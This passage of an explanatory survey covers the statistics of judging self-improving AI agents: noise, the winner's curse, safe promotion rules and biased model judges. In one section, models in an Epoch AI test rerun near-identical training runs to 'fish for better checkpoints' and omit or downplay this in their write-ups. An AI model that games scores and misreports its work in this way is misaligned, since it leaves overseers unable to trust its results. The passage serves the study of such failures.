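The paired sign test uses the same counts. If the two agents are equally good, each is equally likely to win any given disagreement. Suppose the candidate wins 24 of the 40 disagreements and loses 16, a gain of 4 points. Equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven 27% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. The candidate would have to win at least 27 of the 40, a gain of 7 points, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

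A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic, since the typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs changed the outcome of about 13 of 58 tasks, or 22%. If independent coin tosses decided whether each of those 13 was a gain or a loss, the change in score would have a standard deviation of √13 / 58, or 6.2 percentage points. Rong He measured a standard deviation of 7.2 points across all the edits, so much of the apparent difference between good and bad edits could be chance.

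The 4.3-point decline that Qwen3.6-27B dismissed was measured on 160 tasks. If we treat each task as pass-or-fail and assume that the outcomes before and after differed on 20% of them, the standard error of the change is 3.5 points, so the decline could easily have been either noise or a real loss.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

The same reasoning gives the number of tasks that a test needs in order to detect a gain of a given size. The convention is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and to ask for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gain four times in five. If d is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree and δ is the true gain, then

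n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

If d = 0.20, detecting a 2-point gain (δ = 0.02) takes roughly 3,900 tasks with pairing. Without pairing, each agent would need about 9,800. Because δ is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks, so detecting a 1-point gain takes almost 16,000 even with pairing. A paired test on 200 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more.

Such tests are too expensive for most self-improvement loops. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task, running a single agent on 3,900 SWE-bench tasks would cost nearly $23,000, slightly more than the whole search cost. SWE-bench Verified also has only 500 tasks.

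When there are too few tasks, it helps to have each agent attempt every task several times. By the estimate above, two attempts by the same web agent give different results on about 15% of tasks, so most of a 20% disagreement between two agents may be prediction noise, which averaging over repeated attempts reduces. Five attempts per task would then lower the number of tasks needed to about 1,600, although each agent would have to make 8,000 attempts.

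Rankings of finished models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Ten runs of the same agent

These formulas rest on assumptions, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary in practice. It combined three models with two harnesses and two sampling settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, without changing the agents between runs, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This gave 60,000 attempts in total.

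The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with one harness. Someone who saw the low score before an edit and the high score after it would report a 5-point improvement from an edit that did nothing. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so on 60 tasks, the number in the Darwin Gödel Machine's second test stage, the standard deviation would be about 4.3 points.

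Scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token. This happened because the software that runs the models rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, lowering the temperature also reduced the average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

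Small differences grow because each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones. DeepSWE-preview's runs on the same task usually diverged by the fifth token at its normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs on a bug in Django, a Python web framework, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. A slight difference in wording then led one run to search a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

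Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. That many runs can show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but more runs do not reduce the uncertainty about how well the tasks represent other work.

### Rerunning the whole loop

When the claim is about a loop, the agents it produces differ from run to run as well. Suppose that a researcher runs the loop R times and scores each finished agent K times on the same tasks. The variance of the average score is then

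(V_loop + V_score / K) / R

where V_loop is the variance in performance between the agents that the loop produces and V_score is the variance between repeated scores of one agent. If the corresponding standard deviations are 3 and 1.5 points, one run of the loop with one score has a standard error of 3.4 points. Scoring that agent ten times only lowers it to 3.0, whereas running the loop three times and scoring each agent once lowers it to 1.9. Extra scoring cannot remove the luck in how the agent came about.

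Ye and colleagues measured this variation in two methods that give a web-browsing agent a written memory. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step procedures and shows all of them to the agent. ReasoningBank writes up to three general lessons after each attempt, successful or not, and retrieves the most relevant ones for the next task. GPT-5-mini both acted as the agent and wrote the memory. For writing the memory, it received the true result of each task, which is more reliable than the model's judgment used in earlier studies.

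Over three runs on WebArena, the agent averaged 54.8% without a memory, 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain over no memory was not statistically significant. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different spreads, gave p = 0.23, meaning that if ReasoningBank had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time. With six runs of each, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. ReasoningBank may well help a little, but six complete runs were not enough to establish that.

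The original ReasoningBank study reported a much larger gain, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues measured a rise from 49.0% to 51.0% with the same model, but they used a different harness and all 812 tasks. They suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already strong. That can explain only part of the difference, because their starting agent scored only 2.3 points higher.

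The memory also seemed to make results less stable. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues compared standard deviations with and without memory in 24 cases, using both methods on 12 groups of tasks. The deviation rose in 17 cases, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. By the sign test, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but the cases are not independent, because both methods are compared with the same runs without memory. The pattern was weaker with other models. Adding ReasoningBank increased the deviation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

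A lucky success can affect later tasks through the agent's memory. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a journey from the straight-line distance between two points. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the method entered the memory and the agent used it on later map tasks. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the method.

Some benchmarks now include controls for these effects. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a set of 120 financial tasks, compares an agent that keeps its experience with a copy that starts every task afresh, in three paired runs. Both do the same tasks in the same order, so subtracting their scores removes much of the variation in difficulty. However, three pairs give only three samples of the course the self-improvement loop can take.

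*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of variation by freezing an agent's memory at several points and running each frozen copy repeatedly on held-out trading tasks. A minority of runs accounted for most of the forgetting. With one method, SkillOpt, the loss of an earlier ability was 0.5 greater on average than that of a non-learning agent, but 5.2 greater in the worst tenth of outcomes. The average is a poor guide for a user whose agent will go through the learning process only once.

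### The order of the tasks

Researchers usually give an agent tasks in the benchmark's numbered order. Ye and colleagues found that this order often runs from easy to hard. In two of the three task groups they plotted, the pass rate of the agent without a memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. An agent that learns as it goes would therefore learn mostly from successful attempts at first.

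They therefore shuffled the tasks. Shuffling cannot affect the agent without a memory, since it starts every task afresh. These are the WebArena results for ReasoningBank with one shuffled order, each an average of three runs:

| Model | No memory | Benchmark's order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

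With GPT-5-mini, the average score over two shuffled orders was 4.5 points below the score without a memory, so the gain from the original order had become a loss. On VisualWebArena, however, where tasks also require the agent to understand images, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher in both shuffled orders than in the original one.

Ye and colleagues suspected that the memory writer had too little information about the tasks. It recommended APIs to an agent that could only use a browser. Grading errors also did damage. In one task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the grader marked this wrong because it accepted only "0". The agent then stored a lesson about checking the customer's other accounts.

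To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer the grading criteria after each task, reports of clicks and other actions that failed, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. With all three, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, and it held steady in the original order. They estimate that these changes recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than it did without a memory, and the cause of the remaining loss is unknown. Grading criteria are also seldom available outside a benchmark.

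Task order can make a single run hard to interpret. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the running average of several agents with memories and found that many peaked early and then declined. On ALFWorld, 140 text-based household tasks, the average for Agent Workflow Memory with Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 51.4%. But a running average can be 100% only until the first failure, so the fall may mean that the memory got worse or that the agent started with a few easy tasks. Dong and colleagues used one fixed order and warn that their results may depend on it.

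Their held-out tests are more informative, because the agent attempts the same unseen tasks at different stages of its learning. On APIBench, which tests the use of programming interfaces, a method called G-Memory raised the score on the stream of tasks from 64.5% to 80.8%. On 120 held-out tasks, the agent scored 67.5% with G-Memory's final memory and 67.8% without a memory. The standard error of each held-out score is about 4 points, so chance could hide a small gain but is unlikely to hide one of 16 points. Some of their other held-out sets are too small to support such a conclusion. The set for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 32 tasks, and three of the methods beat the agent without a memory by 3.1 points, or one task.

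## How choosing the highest score creates false gains

A test can score a candidate too high or too low. A self-improvement loop runs dozens or hundreds of these tests and keeps the versions that score highest. A version may reach the top because it is better, because it was lucky, or both, so its score tends to overstate its true performance. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the prize the most.

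### A loop in which no candidate is better

Chen and colleagues calculate how much progress a loop appears to make when it makes none. Their null loop scores a starting agent and then a series of candidates with the same true performance. Their scores differ only because of errors, which are drawn independently from one distribution. The loop replaces its current agent with any candidate that scores higher.

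Because the incumbent always holds the highest score so far, a candidate has to set a new record to replace it. The first candidate has to beat one earlier score, which happens with probability 1/2. The second has to beat two, which happens with probability 1/3, and so on. After N candidates, the expected number of promotions is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This comes to 2.9 promotions for 25 candidates, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. Scores on a small benchmark often tie, and a tied candidate is not promoted, so the real numbers would be slightly lower.

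The development score rises with each promotion. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is σ × m, where m is the expected maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. For 99 candidates (N = 99), m is 2.51. An audit whose errors are independent of the loop's choices would show an average gain of zero.

For a score near 50%, σ is the standard error of a single run, which depends on the number of tasks. A null loop with 99 candidates would report these gains:

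| Tasks per candidate | σ | Expected false gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 16.2 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 3,900 | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |

The null loop's score would also climb quickly and then level off, much as it would in a loop that found the easy improvements first. About half of the 4.2 promotions come from the first ten candidates, and only 0.7 come from the last 50. A longer search adds little to the false gain, since m rises only from 2.51 to 3.24 when the number of scores goes from 100 to 1,000.

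### When candidates share their tasks

These figures treat the scores as independent, as if each candidate had its own set of tasks. Most loops give all candidates the same tasks, so much of the error cancels out when the loop compares candidates. If the errors were identical, the loop would promote nothing, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Suppose that the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ. The expected false gain is then

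σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

If two equally good agents each pass about half of the tasks and disagree on 20% of them, ρ is 0.6. On 200 shared tasks, the false gain from 99 candidates is then about 5.6 points instead of 8.9. The expected number of promotions stays at 4.2 because the shared part of the error moves all the scores equally, without changing their order.

Some experimenters create this correlation on purpose. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had language models search for better training recipes in what it calls a speedrun. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, affected the results much more than repeating a run with the same seed. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, the model discovered this on its own. It could then compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect differences that an ordinary comparison using the same amount of compute would miss. However, a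 recipe that wins on one seed may lose on others.

Real loops differ from the null loop in other ways. A useless edit often makes the agent worse, and a worse candidate needs more luck to win than an equally good one. Later candidates also build on earlier ones, so their errors cannot be treated as similar random draws. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not an upper limit. A researcher can estimate the false gain in a particular loop by running a null control, which is the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help, and measuring how much the score still rises.

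The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench is far larger than a null loop would produce on 200 tasks. He's simulation produced a rise of that size from edits whose average effect was zero. But unlike the edits in a null loop, some of these helped and others hurt, so the search could keep the ones that helped.

### The curse when a candidate really is better

A winner with a real advantage usually has some luck as well, and the size of the correction depends on how much candidates truly differ. If true effects and errors are both roughly normal, the best estimate of an edit's true effect is

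average effect + [V_true / (V_true + V_error)] × (measured effect − average effect)

where V_true is the variance of the true effects and V_error the variance of the errors.

The logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run give rough values for these. The measured change per edit averaged 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.2, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.2. That leaves 7.2² − 6.2² ≈ 13 for V_true, or 26% of the total variance. An edit that appeared to add 10 points would then have added 1.1 + 0.26 × 8.9, or about 3.4 points. The estimate of V_true is very uncertain because it comes from only 39 edits, so the 3.4 only illustrates roughly how much to discount a large gain on a 58-task test.

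The discount matters most where an agent can choose how many times to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had that choice. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for the later stage of a language model's training. The method had to beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

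When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs, which meant random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model being trained). If the random errors are normally distributed, the best of five identical runs will score on average 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of ten 1.5. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol left them out.

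Epoch excluded the gains from the reruns. Fable 5's technique then showed no improvement. Sol's method reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and the part that Epoch accepted reached 15% after an adjustment for slower training. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, although Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The false gain would have been the same whatever the reason. Epoch could remove it because it had the transcripts. A reader with only Sol's write-up would not have known how many runs its best result came from.

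### Selection, repetition and reuse

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* separates three ways in which a loop can arrive at a false promotion. They call for different remedies.

Within-round selection happens when a loop scores several candidates at once and keeps the one with the highest score. If eight candidates are no better than the current agent, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes.

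The risk of a false gain accumulates over many rounds of testing. A run of 200 rounds with eight candidates each involves 1,600 tests. If none of the candidates were better and each had a 5% chance of passing, 80 would pass on average. Using new tasks in every round would not prevent this. The usual remedy, both for choosing the highest score and for testing repeatedly, is to require stronger evidence in each test, for instance by dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

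Adaptive reuse can occur only when the loop tests new candidates on tasks whose earlier results helped shape those candidates. A standard test assumes that the candidate was developed independently of the tasks in the test. Once an improver has seen which tasks the last version failed, or even just which changes raised the score, the next candidate depends partly on those tasks. It may do better on them without being better at others.

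Suppose we fill in 100 answer sheets for a benchmark of 200 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each answer. Each sheet has a true performance of 50%, but the best one has an expected score of about 59%. The extra 9 points come entirely from the winner's curse. If we then keep the sheets that scored above 50% (about 47 of them) and make a new sheet from their majority answer to each question, the vote combines their small advantages on these 200 questions. The new sheet will score about 66%, although it would still get 50% on new questions.

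With 1,000 sheets, the best single one scores about 61%, while the majority vote scores about 90%. The false gain from choosing a winner grows very slowly with the number of attempts, but a procedure that combines earlier results can come close to a perfect score. A self-improvement loop does something similar if it collects many edits that were each slightly lucky on the same tasks and combines them in one agent. The loop may also receive more information than the coin-tossing procedure, which uses only total scores, because many improvers read the full record of a failed task.

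### Restricting what the scores give away

Statisticians and computer scientists worked on adaptive reuse before language-model agents existed. One of their solutions is to limit how much the person or program proposing changes learns about the test.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that divides the data into a development set, which the analyst may examine freely, and a holdout set, which only the method can read. For each candidate, the method computes a score on both sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the development score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the query toward a fixed limit. Once that limit is reached, it returns no more scores. The method also adds noise to the threshold.

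The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the members are the test items, and if no single item can noticeably change the answers, the analyst cannot tune a candidate to individual items. The same holdout can serve for a great many queries because only those that expose overfitting use up the budget. The drawback for agents is that the method needs a lot of data, since the noise must be large enough to hide one item, and on 200 tasks one item changes the score by half a percentage point.

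Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* (2015) for machine learning competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Most coin-tossed answer sheets would then receive the same reply, so the entrant could not tell which were slightly above average, as the majority vote requires. With a margin of 5 points and a first score of 50%, a later sheet would need at least 111 correct answers out of 200 to change the displayed score, which only about 7% of sheets achieve. Another change would then require a score above 60%.

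The Ladder also hides small real improvements until they add up to a full step. The theoretical limit on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items, so halving that limit takes eight times as many items. The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best score on the leaderboard, but it does not limit how often a loop promotes a candidate that is no better than its predecessor.

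### Why older benchmarks suffered less than expected

Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years without the worst-case damage. Chen and colleagues point to studies of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Slightly harder images are a more likely explanation for the drop than overfitting to the old test through years of reuse. If reuse had inflated the old scores, each further improvement on the old test should have brought a smaller improvement on the new one. The improvements did not shrink in this way, and the models kept nearly the same ranking.

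Kaggle splits a competition's test data into a public part, whose scores entrants see as they work, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in over a hundred competitions and found little sign that entrants had substantially overfitted the public part.

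Test size probably explains some of this. The ImageNet test that researchers use most has 50,000 images, so any advantage gained by chance is small. People also submit fewer entries than a program can, and they seldom try to exploit the errors in a leaderboard in the way shown in the coin-tossing example.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation for research agents in the title of their paper, *What Fits (into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Arguments of this kind rest on counting. If a description of b bits is enough to specify the final system, then the search had at most 2ᵇ possible outcomes, however many experiments it ran. With 95% probability, no system on that list has a score on n test items that overstates its true performance by more than

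√[(b × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)]

A short description therefore limits how closely a system can fit the chance features of a particular test. Describing a choice of model and a few settings may take 100 bits, about as much as six tokens can hold if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. On 10,000 test items, the limit on overstatement is then 6 points, which is low enough to be useful, and the actual overstatement may be much smaller.

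On 200 tasks, the limit for the same 100 bits is 43 points, which rules out almost nothing. A rewritten harness may also be thousands of tokens long. ImageNet and Kaggle therefore give good reason to doubt that every reused benchmark is worthless, but much weaker evidence about an agent that edits its own code against a few hundred tasks.

### Promotion rules that limit the error

A loop can also promote a candidate only when there is enough evidence that it is better, as an alternative to hiding scores. Several recent systems do this, but their guarantees cover different mistakes.

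*SGM* (2025), by Xuening Wu and colleagues, describes a statistical Gödel machine, which replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test. It sets one limit on the probability of error for the whole run and divides that limit among the tests, so the guarantee accounts for the number of tests.

*PACE* (2026), by Zayx Shawn, limits the risk of error for each decision separately. Its tests are anytime-valid, which means the loop can check the results after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the experimenter stops at a favourable moment. Stopping early saves money on clear cases, but a 5% risk per decision still adds up over a long run.

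According to *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, the guarantees of both rules assume that each candidate is independent of the tasks used to test it. The paper's own rule, REUSE, drops this assumption but restricts what the improver receives from the evaluation tasks. The improver sees only which candidate the loop promoted, if any, not any scores or records of failed tasks. It can use separate development data without limit.

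Even these decisions reveal something about the evaluation tasks, since a promotion shows that a certain change did well on them. REUSE accounts for this by counting all the comparisons that the decisions could lead to. Once the starting agent, the development data and the improver's random choices are fixed, the evaluation tasks can influence the search only through the sequence of promotion decisions. One could in principle list the incumbent and the candidates that would follow every possible sequence without looking at the evaluation tasks, so a sign test is valid for each comparison on the list. The real run makes some of these comparisons, and if the error probabilities of the whole list add up to no more than 5%, the probability of any false promotion in the run is at most 5%.

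Let α be the limit for the run, K the number of candidates per round, t the current round and p the number of promotions so far. There are

H = C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

possible histories with p promotions, because C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds in which they happened, and each of them could have gone to any of K candidates. REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K]

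The factor t(t + 1) spreads the limit over the rounds, and the loop can run for any number of rounds because the sum 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … never exceeds 1. The factor (p + 1)(p + 2) spreads the limit over promotions in the same way. Dividing by K accounts for the choice among the current candidates, and dividing by H accounts for the adaptive reuse.

REUSE also divides δ between the sign test that decides whether to promote the candidate and a lower bound on how much the candidate has gained. The loop adds up these bounds to certify a minimum total improvement over the starting agent. It keeps that total for auditors and hides it from the improver.

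### What the guarantee costs on a 200-task benchmark

Suppose α = 0.05, each round has eight candidates, and the sign test is allotted half of δ. Round 1 has only one possible history, so δ is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8) = 0.0016 and the sign test's share is 0.0008. If the candidate and the incumbent are equally good, the candidate wins all M disagreements with probability 1/2ᴹ. For ten wins and no losses, this probability is 0.00098, slightly above 0.0008, so a candidate that loses no tasks needs at least 11 wins.

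By round 50, after three promotions, there are 18,424 × 512, or about 9.4 million, possible histories. The significance threshold for the sign test can then be at most 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a candidate with no losses needs at least 48 wins to pass.

The next table compares this with two rules. One tests every candidate at the 5% level, as a simplified form of PACE would. The other divides the 5% equally among 1,600 tests, as a simplified form of SGM would. The last column assumes that the two agents' results differ on 40 of 200 tasks.

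| Rule | Wins needed without a loss | Wins needed out of 40 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | 5 | 26 |
| 5% divided among 1,600 tests | 15 | 33 |
| REUSE, round 1 | 11 | 31 |
| REUSE, round 50 after three promotions | 48 | impossible |

In the first round, REUSE requires a net gain of 22 tasks out of 200, or 11 points. This is a large gain, but an agent with a bare harness may achieve it by adding a missing tool. By round 50, the candidate must repair 48 of the 200 tasks, a gain of 24 points, without breaking any. If the incumbent already solves more than 152 tasks, fewer than 48 remain to repair, so no candidate can pass.

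A larger benchmark helps. For agents that disagree on a fraction d of n tasks, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√[2d × ln(2/δ) / n]

With d = 0.20 this gives:

| Evaluation tasks | Round 1 | Round 50 after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.0 points | none |
| 2,000 | 3.8 points | 8.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |

The loop can also use the development data to choose one candidate per round and test only that one on the evaluation tasks. K then becomes 1, and the number of wins required falls from 11 to 8 in round 1 and from 48 to 36 in round 50. Most edits would still win too few tasks to meet these thresholds on a set of 200. On a small benchmark, setting aside development data would also leave fewer tasks for evaluation.

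A better formula would probably not remove the problem. The paper on REUSE proves that, for a broad class of rules that compare a test statistic with a threshold, the threshold has to rise in a similar way with the number of rounds and promotions. If it stays too low, an improver that sees only promotion decisions can eventually cause a false promotion. The proof uses an improver built to exploit the rule, so an ordinary one may do less harm. The remaining option is to bring in new evaluation tasks periodically, which the paper leaves for future work.

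### The REUSE experiment

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* used a problem with much more data than agent benchmarks have. The task was to classify forest into seven types from a table of measurements. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a small machine learning program, such as a different type of classifier, different input columns or new settings. The rules chose among the proposals using the same evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples in every round. Another 50,000 examples, which no rule could use, provided the estimate of true performance. A promotion counted as false if the new version did no better than its predecessor on these 50,000 examples.

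There were 30 runs of each rule at each size. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation examples, where "overstatement" is the gain on the evaluation set minus the gain on the 50,000 held-out examples:

| Rule | True gain | Promotions per run | False promotions | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of up to eight | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 (19%) | 0.43 points |
| Elite, a population of the best versions | 6.72 points | 14.3 | 89 (21%) | 0.47 points |
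| 5% for each test (PACE-style) | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 (2%) | 0.31 points |
| 5% divided among all tests (SGM-style) | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 points |

None of REUSE's roughly 96 promotions were false, while the worst of the other rules made one false promotion in five. Yet the simplest rule, which promotes the highest scorer whenever it beats the incumbent, had nearly the same true gain as REUSE. With 10,000 evaluation examples, both gained 7.19 points. The 5% test gained 7.23 points, with three false promotions in 30 runs.

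Many of the false promotions must have done little harm, since the runs that contained them ended so well. Promoting a version that is about as good as the one it replaced sets the loop back very little, and the loop can still find a real improvement in the next round. Some of the promotions may not have been false. If two versions disagree on 5% of the 50,000 held-out examples, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.1 points, so the count of false promotions will include some tiny improvements that were measured as losses by chance.

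The standard errors also imply that the true gain varied more between runs with REUSE, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the simplest rule. Someone who runs the loop once and cares only about the final program might therefore reasonably prefer the simplest rule. REUSE is more useful to someone who must vouch for each change, for example because every new version goes straight to customers.

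The comparison with the SGM-style rule is harder to interpret. REUSE gained three times as much, but not because it accepts weaker evidence. With eight candidates and half of δ for the sign test, it requires stronger evidence than the SGM-style rule's evenly divided 5% from round 7 on, or earlier if it has already promoted a candidate. The two searches must also have produced different candidates, so the table reflects differences in candidates as well as rules. The SGM-style and PACE-style rules are simplified versions, so their results are weak evidence of how the original systems would perform.

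The simplest rule overstated a true gain of 7.04 points by only 0.43, but that small overstatement may not carry over to agents either. Real improvements of several points were available in this task, and 2,000 evaluation examples were enough to distinguish many of them from chance. On 200 agent tasks, a null loop with 99 candidates would show a gain of about 5.6 points from chance alone. That much noise could easily cause a loop to promote a harmful edit as well as a useless one.

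### Retesting the winner

Even when a loop can't run thousands of tasks, testing the winner again and discarding its original score can remove much of the winner's curse. The new score also has random error, but that error did not affect which candidate won.

How much a second run of the winner helps depends on why its first score was too high. Ye and colleagues' results for a web-browsing agent imply that two attempts by the same agent disagree on about 15% of tasks. If two different but equally good agents disagree on 20%, about three quarters of the random difference between them comes from the model's sampling, and the rest from how well each agent happens to suit these particular tasks. In the null loop with 200 shared tasks, a second run would reduce the expected false gain from 5.6 points to about 1.5. Only new tasks can remove the remaining 1.5 points, because the winner will suit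 the old tasks just as well the second time.

New tasks are most valuable for the final choice. Suppose a loop uses one set of tasks to guide the search and a second set of 200 to choose among the last five versions. If the five are equally good, the chosen version's score on the second set will overstate its performance by about 2.6 points on average. An unbiased estimate therefore requires a third set of tasks that the loop has not used for any choice.

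## When a language model judges the agent it helps to improve

Testing the winning agent on new tasks removes much of the luck from its score, but it does not correct a faulty grader. Software tests can show whether a bug is gone, and an answer key can show whether a sum is right. Most essays, research reports and customer conversations have no such check, so loops that improve agents at this kind of work often rely on a model judge, which is a language model or other learned scorer that grades outputs. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the loop will tend to produce agents that give more answers of that kind.

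### How a verdict changes the agent

A single round of a self-improvement loop may require hundreds of thousands of grades, which would be impractical for people to provide. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues coded, 34 (38%) use a model judge to guide the loop at least in part, and in 20 of these the system judges its own outputs.

*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, describes judges whose scores steer training and judges whose comments help to revise an output. For training, the model writes several answers to the same request, and the judge scores each one. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers then form a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The pair records only which answer scored higher, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one.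 When the answers are about equally good, a small bias in the judge can determine which one the model learns to prefer.

A prompt edit leaves the model's weights unchanged. The judge describes what was wrong with an output, the improver turns that criticism into a new instruction, and the judge scores the resulting candidate. A mistaken judge can therefore lead the improver to make a bad edit and then approve it.

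### Position, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. Researchers usually run the comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Judges also tend to prefer longer answers and text that they or similar models wrote. This self-preference can persist even when the judge has an objective scoring guide, according to work that Chen and colleagues cite.

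*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) shows how much length can matter. It reports results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and one with a statistical correction for length. Two versions of the same model differed mainly in how strongly their training favoured short answers:

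| Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,063 characters | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 1,806 characters | 32.0% | 35.8% |

The raw figures favour the longer answers by 4 points, while the corrected ones favour the shorter answers by 1 point.

The wording of the judge's instructions can have an even larger effect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge programs without running them. With strict instructions, it accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With more balanced instructions, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. The model could not reliably tell correct programs from wrong ones with either set of instructions.

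A judge's bias can distort the comparison between a candidate and the incumbent when the candidate can gain more from it. For example, if the judge favors long answers, a candidate can gain an advantage by writing longer answers than the incumbent does. A bias that adds the same amount to every score cancels out when the loop compares the two.

### A model that trains on its own grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and grade them. In round 1, they trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each of the next two rounds, a separate model wrote new requests. The current model wrote four answers to each request and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. They then used DPO to train the next model on the best and worst answers.

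| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
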